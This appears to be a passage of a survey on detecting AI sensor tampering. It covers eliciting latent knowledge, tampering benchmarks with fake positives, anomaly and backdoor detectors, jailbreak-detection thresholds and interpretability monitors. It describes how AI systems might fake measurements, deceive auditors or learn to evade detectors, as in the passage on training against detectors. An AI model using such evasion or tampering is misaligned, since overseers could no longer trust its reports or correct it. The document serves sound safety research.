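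A prize-winning proposal in the contest distinguished the two reporters by how abruptly their answers change. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each further attempt. On the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second, too fast for the camera to record. The direct translator reports on all ten attempts that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports this on the first nine, but on the tenth it reports that the diamond is safe. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

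ARC replies that a small change in the predictor's state may represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" to one reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then be the ones that change abruptly.

Since any single penalty may fail, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator is unlikely to report tampering that people would miss, so a lone warning is more likely to come from an honest reporter. This works only if at least one reporter is honest about the plan, and if the developers haven't rewarded any of them for raising alarms.

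### How often honesty might emerge anyway

Experiments with language models give some evidence on what the theorems leave open. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves, with no human answers. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels with a high score on

α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions),

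where α sets the balance between the two parts. The idea is that labels which predict one another well probably all reflect a single concept that the model already has, such as whether a solution is mathematically correct.

In one test, the model had to say which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. People were right 60 percent of the time. The model was right 80 percent of the time without training on correct labels, the same as when the researchers trained it on them. Developers can therefore sometimes get better answers from a model than they could give themselves. But the method did no better than guessing when the researchers arbitrarily defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality.

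A more worrying possibility for ELK is that the labels identify the wrong concept, such as what a person would believe. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They asked models which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. In some versions, a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. They tried methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy questions, including one trained on comparisons of two numbers. Accuracy fell when the distracting feature stood out strongly to the model, and no method was reliable.

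Problems also arose when nearly all the training examples were of one kind. This matters for detecting tampering, because a developer might have thousands of honest recordings and few or no faked ones. Combining several methods only partly helped. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so newer systems might do better. None of the tasks involved an AI that had arranged the evidence itself.

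## Detecting tampering in the system's internal computation

Training a reporter may produce a human simulator, whose answers are no better than a person's. Developers could avoid this problem by checking whether the AI arrived at its prediction in the usual way, instead of asking it questions.

If a plan involves hanging a photograph of the diamond over the SmartVault's lens, the predictor's forecast depends on the photograph instead of the diamond, so a different internal computation should produce the forecast. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for such differences. Developers record the predictor's internal activity in cases they understand, and treat a new forecast as suspicious if it seems to come from a different computation.

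ARC has tried to build a general solution on this idea. Genuine readings fit together because they all come from one real scene, but someone has to design faked readings to do so. To detect the faking, developers would not need to know how it worked or have examples of it. But they would have to distinguish tampering from harmless new situations, such as a new type of lock, which could also change the computation.

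### A benchmark with known fakes

To test such methods, researchers need cases where they know the truth but can withhold it from the method. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four such datasets, built at Redwood Research. Each has a *trusted set*, in which every measurement matches the outcome, and an *untrusted set*, in which some measurements may be false.

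When all the measurements are good, the case is a *real positive* if the outcome is also good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad. A detection method can use the measurements in both the trusted and untrusted sets, but it has no access to the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

In practice, an overseer could have similar data if an AI first learns by imitating people, because at that stage the overseer can understand what the AI does and rule out tampering. After reinforcement learning, the AI's actions may become too hard to understand.

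| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in the vault after a program runs | Three properties of the vault's contents | The program removes the diamond and falsifies all three properties |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses transactions | The AI deceives the auditor |
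| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition, which triggers three changes to it | Whether the changed text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar changes |
| Function correctness | A short program does what its description requires | Test cases | A faulty program passes every test |

In the stories, GPT-4's judgments serve as the ground truth for both what the auditor would find and whether the money is really there. Some of the fictional AIs hack or forge documents to make a real profit, so a detector cannot succeed just by looking for crime.

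The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Suppose a method gives two real positives 0.9 and 0.6, and two fakes 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one real positive and one fake, it ranks three correctly, so it scores 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Roger and his co-authors also trained the same models on the true outcomes, which gives a ceiling for each dataset.

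### The vault as a computer program

In the diamond dataset, the vault is a Python list that starts with one item, a diamond. Lines of code labelled "protector" and "robber" then change the list or the functions that inspect it. The program then prints the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault, along with a description of the contents. Both numbers should be 5, and the description should include the word "Diamond".

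Three examples show how the measurements and the outcome can differ:

| What the code does | What remains | Shine | Hardness | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds shiny glass to the end of the list, then removes the last item | Diamond | 5 | 5 | Includes "Diamond" |
| Removes the last item | Nothing | Not 5 | Not 5 | No "Diamond" |
| Puts a hard rock at the front, replaces the shine and description functions, then removes the last item | Rock | 5 | 5 | Includes "Diamond" |

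The last example is a fake positive. The rock is as hard as a diamond, so the hardness measurement is correct but misleading, as with staging. The other two measurements are false because the code has replaced the functions that produce them.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for such actions, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 hard ones, which can. Trusted programs use only the easy templates. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs, and 10 percent of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

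The final test leaves out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been good even if it were not. A detector might reasonably flag these cases for tampering or pass them because the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues accept either approach, since both would remove the incentive to fake a good result. The scores therefore do not show how often a detector would reject a plan that tampers with a sensor but still protects the diamond.

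### Learning from failed fakes

*Probing for evidence of tampering*, the best method on most of the datasets, relies on fakes that only partly succeed. Suppose the code removes the diamond but replaces only the shine function. The measured shine is still 5, but the other two measurements show the diamond is gone. This disagreement is a sign of tampering, even if nobody knows how the tampering happened.

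The method has three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements from the program.
2. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree.
3. Use the probe to rank untrusted programs whose measurements are all good.

In the diamond data, the probe never trains on a complete fake, but it can learn from about 3,000 programs with conflicting measurements. It may still detect complete fakes if they look similar to partial ones inside the model. It might fail if an AI used a method that either worked completely or left no trace.

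*Exclusion fine-tuning* instead tries to make the model's combined prediction, that all the measurements will be good, depend on the diamond. The model learns to predict each individual measurement on all the data. But it learns the combined prediction only from trusted programs and from untrusted programs with at least one bad measurement. (Roger and colleagues describe the opposite exclusion in words, but their formula and their reasoning point to this one.)

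In these examples, the combined result almost always matches the truth. If all the measurements are positive, the program is trusted and the diamond is there, and if any is negative, the diamond is almost certainly gone. The model can therefore predict the combined result from whether the diamond is there, without computing which measurements the code has falsified. A fake positive should then get a low score.

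However, all the untrusted programs in this part of the training have a bad combined result, so the model could also learn that unfamiliar programs are bad. That would not help it distinguish real positives from fake ones.

### How close the methods came to the ceiling

The methods depend on a model that predicts the measurements well, and the four models differed considerably in how well they did this. The middle column below gives the chance that a model ranked a good individual measurement above a bad one.

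| Dataset | Predicting individual measurements | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but was far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but was not close to the ceiling |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No method significantly narrowed the gap between the baselines and the ceiling |

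The baselines were models trained in the ordinary way on the measurements. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamond data, and in another that four methods did. Exclusion fine-tuning did well on the diamond data but poorly on the stories, so success on one kind of tampering did not carry over to another.

Tampering was hard to detect in the function correctness task partly because the model was poor at predicting both the test results and whether the programs were correct, and a detector cannot extract information that the model does not represent.

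The model may also not have needed to work out whether a program was correct. In one example, a program is supposed to add two numbers but only doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, which are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A model can predict that it passes by calculating 2 × 1 and 2 × 2, without considering 1 + 2, where the program would give the wrong answer.

Partial failures are also less informative in this dataset. If a faulty program passes four tests out of five, the cause is usually an ordinary mistake, so the conflicting results are not strong evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues consider this dataset and the text properties less realistic for that reason.

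### Models that sometimes answer like Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the broader idea on two small language models. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". Their anomaly detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to identify the Bob-like cases among hard questions.

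Many of the detectors measured how far the model's internal activity was from its trusted average. If a single value averages 10 and typically varies by 2, a new value of 16 is three typical deviations away. The *Mahalanobis distance*, D, extends this to many values that may rise and fall together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new activity, μ is the trusted average, and Σ describes how the trusted values vary together.

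The average scores across detectors varied greatly between tasks, and on one task between models:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on all four tasks, but on the sentiment task the detectors did about as well as guessing. The scores on the population task are harder to interpret, because the correct answers were nearly all "true" for the easy questions and nearly all "false" for the hard ones.

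Some apparent successes may also come from superficial clues. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by noticing that the name was missing. When the researchers varied the names, detection became harder on most tasks.

Combining detectors may not help much, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. The scores of two detectors based on internal activity had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers of the model. A detector based on how changes to the activity affected the answer had a lower correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement. Johnston and his co-authors think that such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests.

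### Checking which predictions depend on the same parts

Besides internal activity, evidence of tampering could come from the effects of changing a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to these parameters and record how each change affects the model's performance on different inputs. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, a change that makes the model worse on one should usually make it worse on the other.

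Here is an invented example with four changes to the parameters. Each number is the resulting change in the model's error:

| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | |
| Normal | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0.99 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The normal input behaves like the trusted one, so it probably relies on the same mechanism. No trusted mechanism seems to explain the suspicious input.

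Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. One language model gave a hostile reply when the prompt contained a marker, and another did so when the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The researchers trained a third model so that normal and triggered inputs produced similar internal activity.

| Backdoor | Four detectors based on internal activity | Functional attribution |
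|---|---|---|
| Simple marker | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to look normal | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

These scores are much better than those for the quirky models, though for a different task. The method needs more computation than one based on internal activity, and it needs trusted inputs that the model both answers correctly and processes normally. If an AI had already tampered on some of the trusted inputs, the detector could learn to treat tampering as normal. In the researchers' tests, performance declined only gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted set contained the same trigger.

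A backdoor is also a convenient target for detection, because its designers add it to a model that otherwise works normally. But an AI that has always planned by predicting sensor readings might use much of the same computation for honest and dishonest plans.

### How training can weaken a detector

Functional attribution scored perfectly on the third backdoor, but the researchers had trained that model to hide differences in its internal activity, which functional attribution does not use. A model trained against functional attribution itself might learn to evade it, so the perfect score does not show that evasion is impossible.

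The same risk exists whenever developers penalise a model for setting off a detector. Suppose a successful fake earns 10 points, honest work earns 6, and setting off the detector loses 8. A fake that sets off the detector earns 2, so training moves the model away from it. The model may learn to work honestly, but if it can learn to fake the result without setting off the detector, it earns the full 10.

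Detectors that use internal activity are especially vulnerable because training changes the network they examine. A probe calculates one weighted sum of perhaps thousands of internal values. A model can evade it while still representing the tampering, as long as the representation leaves this sum unchanged. The agent in REALab evaded its detector through its behaviour, by learning to move its blocks gradually, whereas this model would do so through its internal activity.

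Developers can keep a detector out of training and use it only to reject plans, but a search for good plans can still select a tampering plan that the detector misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate plans involve tampering, and the detector rejects 95 of those 100. If the five it misses have the best predicted footage, the search will choose one of them, and the detector will not have reduced the risk.

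### Choosing when to raise an alarm

A detector with a good ranking score can still miss most attacks, depending on the threshold the overseer chooses for raising an alarm. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors that use a model's internal activity to recognise *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safety training. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, the detector caught 11 percent at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 7.6 percent.

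The choice of reference examples also mattered. With a Mistral model, the detection rate for the same attacks ranged from zero to 100 percent when only those examples changed, while the overall ranking score stayed relatively stable. An overseer therefore could not infer the detection rate from the ranking score alone.

False alarms also become a problem when tampering is rare. If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest plans, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 plans. The overseer would have to investigate about 56 alarms for each real case found. That might be acceptable for occasional large projects, but not for an AI that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

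### Translating internal activity into text

Alarms are easier to investigate if people can see what the model was representing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into text. One language model writes a description of the activity, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information.

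During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model's internal activity appeared to represent the situation as a test, but its output did not mention this. They had to check these findings with other methods because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could mislead a human reader and still help the second model reconstruct the activity.

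Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team had also shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

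Such tools are becoming more necessary because the alternatives may be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

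An imperfect monitor can still provide useful evidence. If it detects reasoning about how to deceive an auditor, the overseer has good reason to stop the model and investigate. The overseer learns much less when the monitor detects nothing.

### The Fermat test and the number 561

Better tools would not help if honest and dishonest predictions came from different mechanisms that no efficient procedure could distinguish. ARC illustrates this possibility with a test for prime numbers.

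The *Fermat test* checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random smaller number a and dividing aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, written aⁿ = a (mod n), then n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

But 561 passes for every choice of a, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17:

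1. If a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. This is Fermat's little theorem.
2. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. All three of these numbers divide 560.
3. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that does not divide a. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0.
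4. The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561.

Numbers like this are called *Carmichael numbers*. They pass the test for a different reason from primes, through a coincidence among their factors.

In ARC's analogy, the primality test corresponds to the sensors, a prime to a good outcome, and a Carmichael number to successful tampering. Suppose someone asks an AI for a number greater than 3 that passes the test and is divisible by 3. No prime qualifies, but the Carmichael number 561 does. Similarly, an AI searching for a way to produce good sensor readings under demanding conditions may find that only tampering works.

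For prime numbers, a better test solves the problem. The *Miller–Rabin test* uses the fact that if n is a prime greater than 2, only 1 and n − 1, among the positive numbers below n, have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. When divided by 561, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the square of 67 also leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime.

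ARC worries that training might produce something like the Fermat test without producing anything like Miller–Rabin. People had the Fermat test for many years before they found stronger ones in the 1970s. One possible solution is to describe a stronger test as a small modification of the weaker one, so that finding it takes little extra training. ARC thinks this may be possible for some primality tests, but has no general way to do it.

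If there were no efficient way to distinguish the mechanisms, training an honest reporter would fail too, because the reporter could not compute honest answers however strongly developers rewarded them. In a sense, the predictor itself would lack the information about whether the people in its predicted footage were real, but it could still help an AI choose plans that disempowered people.

### How likely this is

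ARC knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms could produce the same result and no known efficient method could tell them apart. Even primality does not qualify, because good tests exist. But this is limited evidence that such mechanisms can always be told apart, since nobody had precisely defined "different mechanisms", and a rule that covered every possible computation would be a remarkable discovery.

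In late 2022, ARC's author guessed that there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the rule was both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. This estimate was about a worst-case guarantee, so it does not imply that detectors would fail 80 percent of the time. ARC thought developers might manage without such a guarantee for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems.

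ARC suggests hardening the sensors and also checking whether an AI understands its situation well enough that the problem does not arise. A predictor that represents how light travels from a diamond to a camera has more information to use than one that treats "the diamond is there" as a bare fact, as the Fermat test treats primality. Developers could also track how hard it is to train an AI to answer simple questions about what is happening around it. If this became harder as the AI's predictions improved, that would be a warning that the predictions no longer depended on anything developers could ask about.
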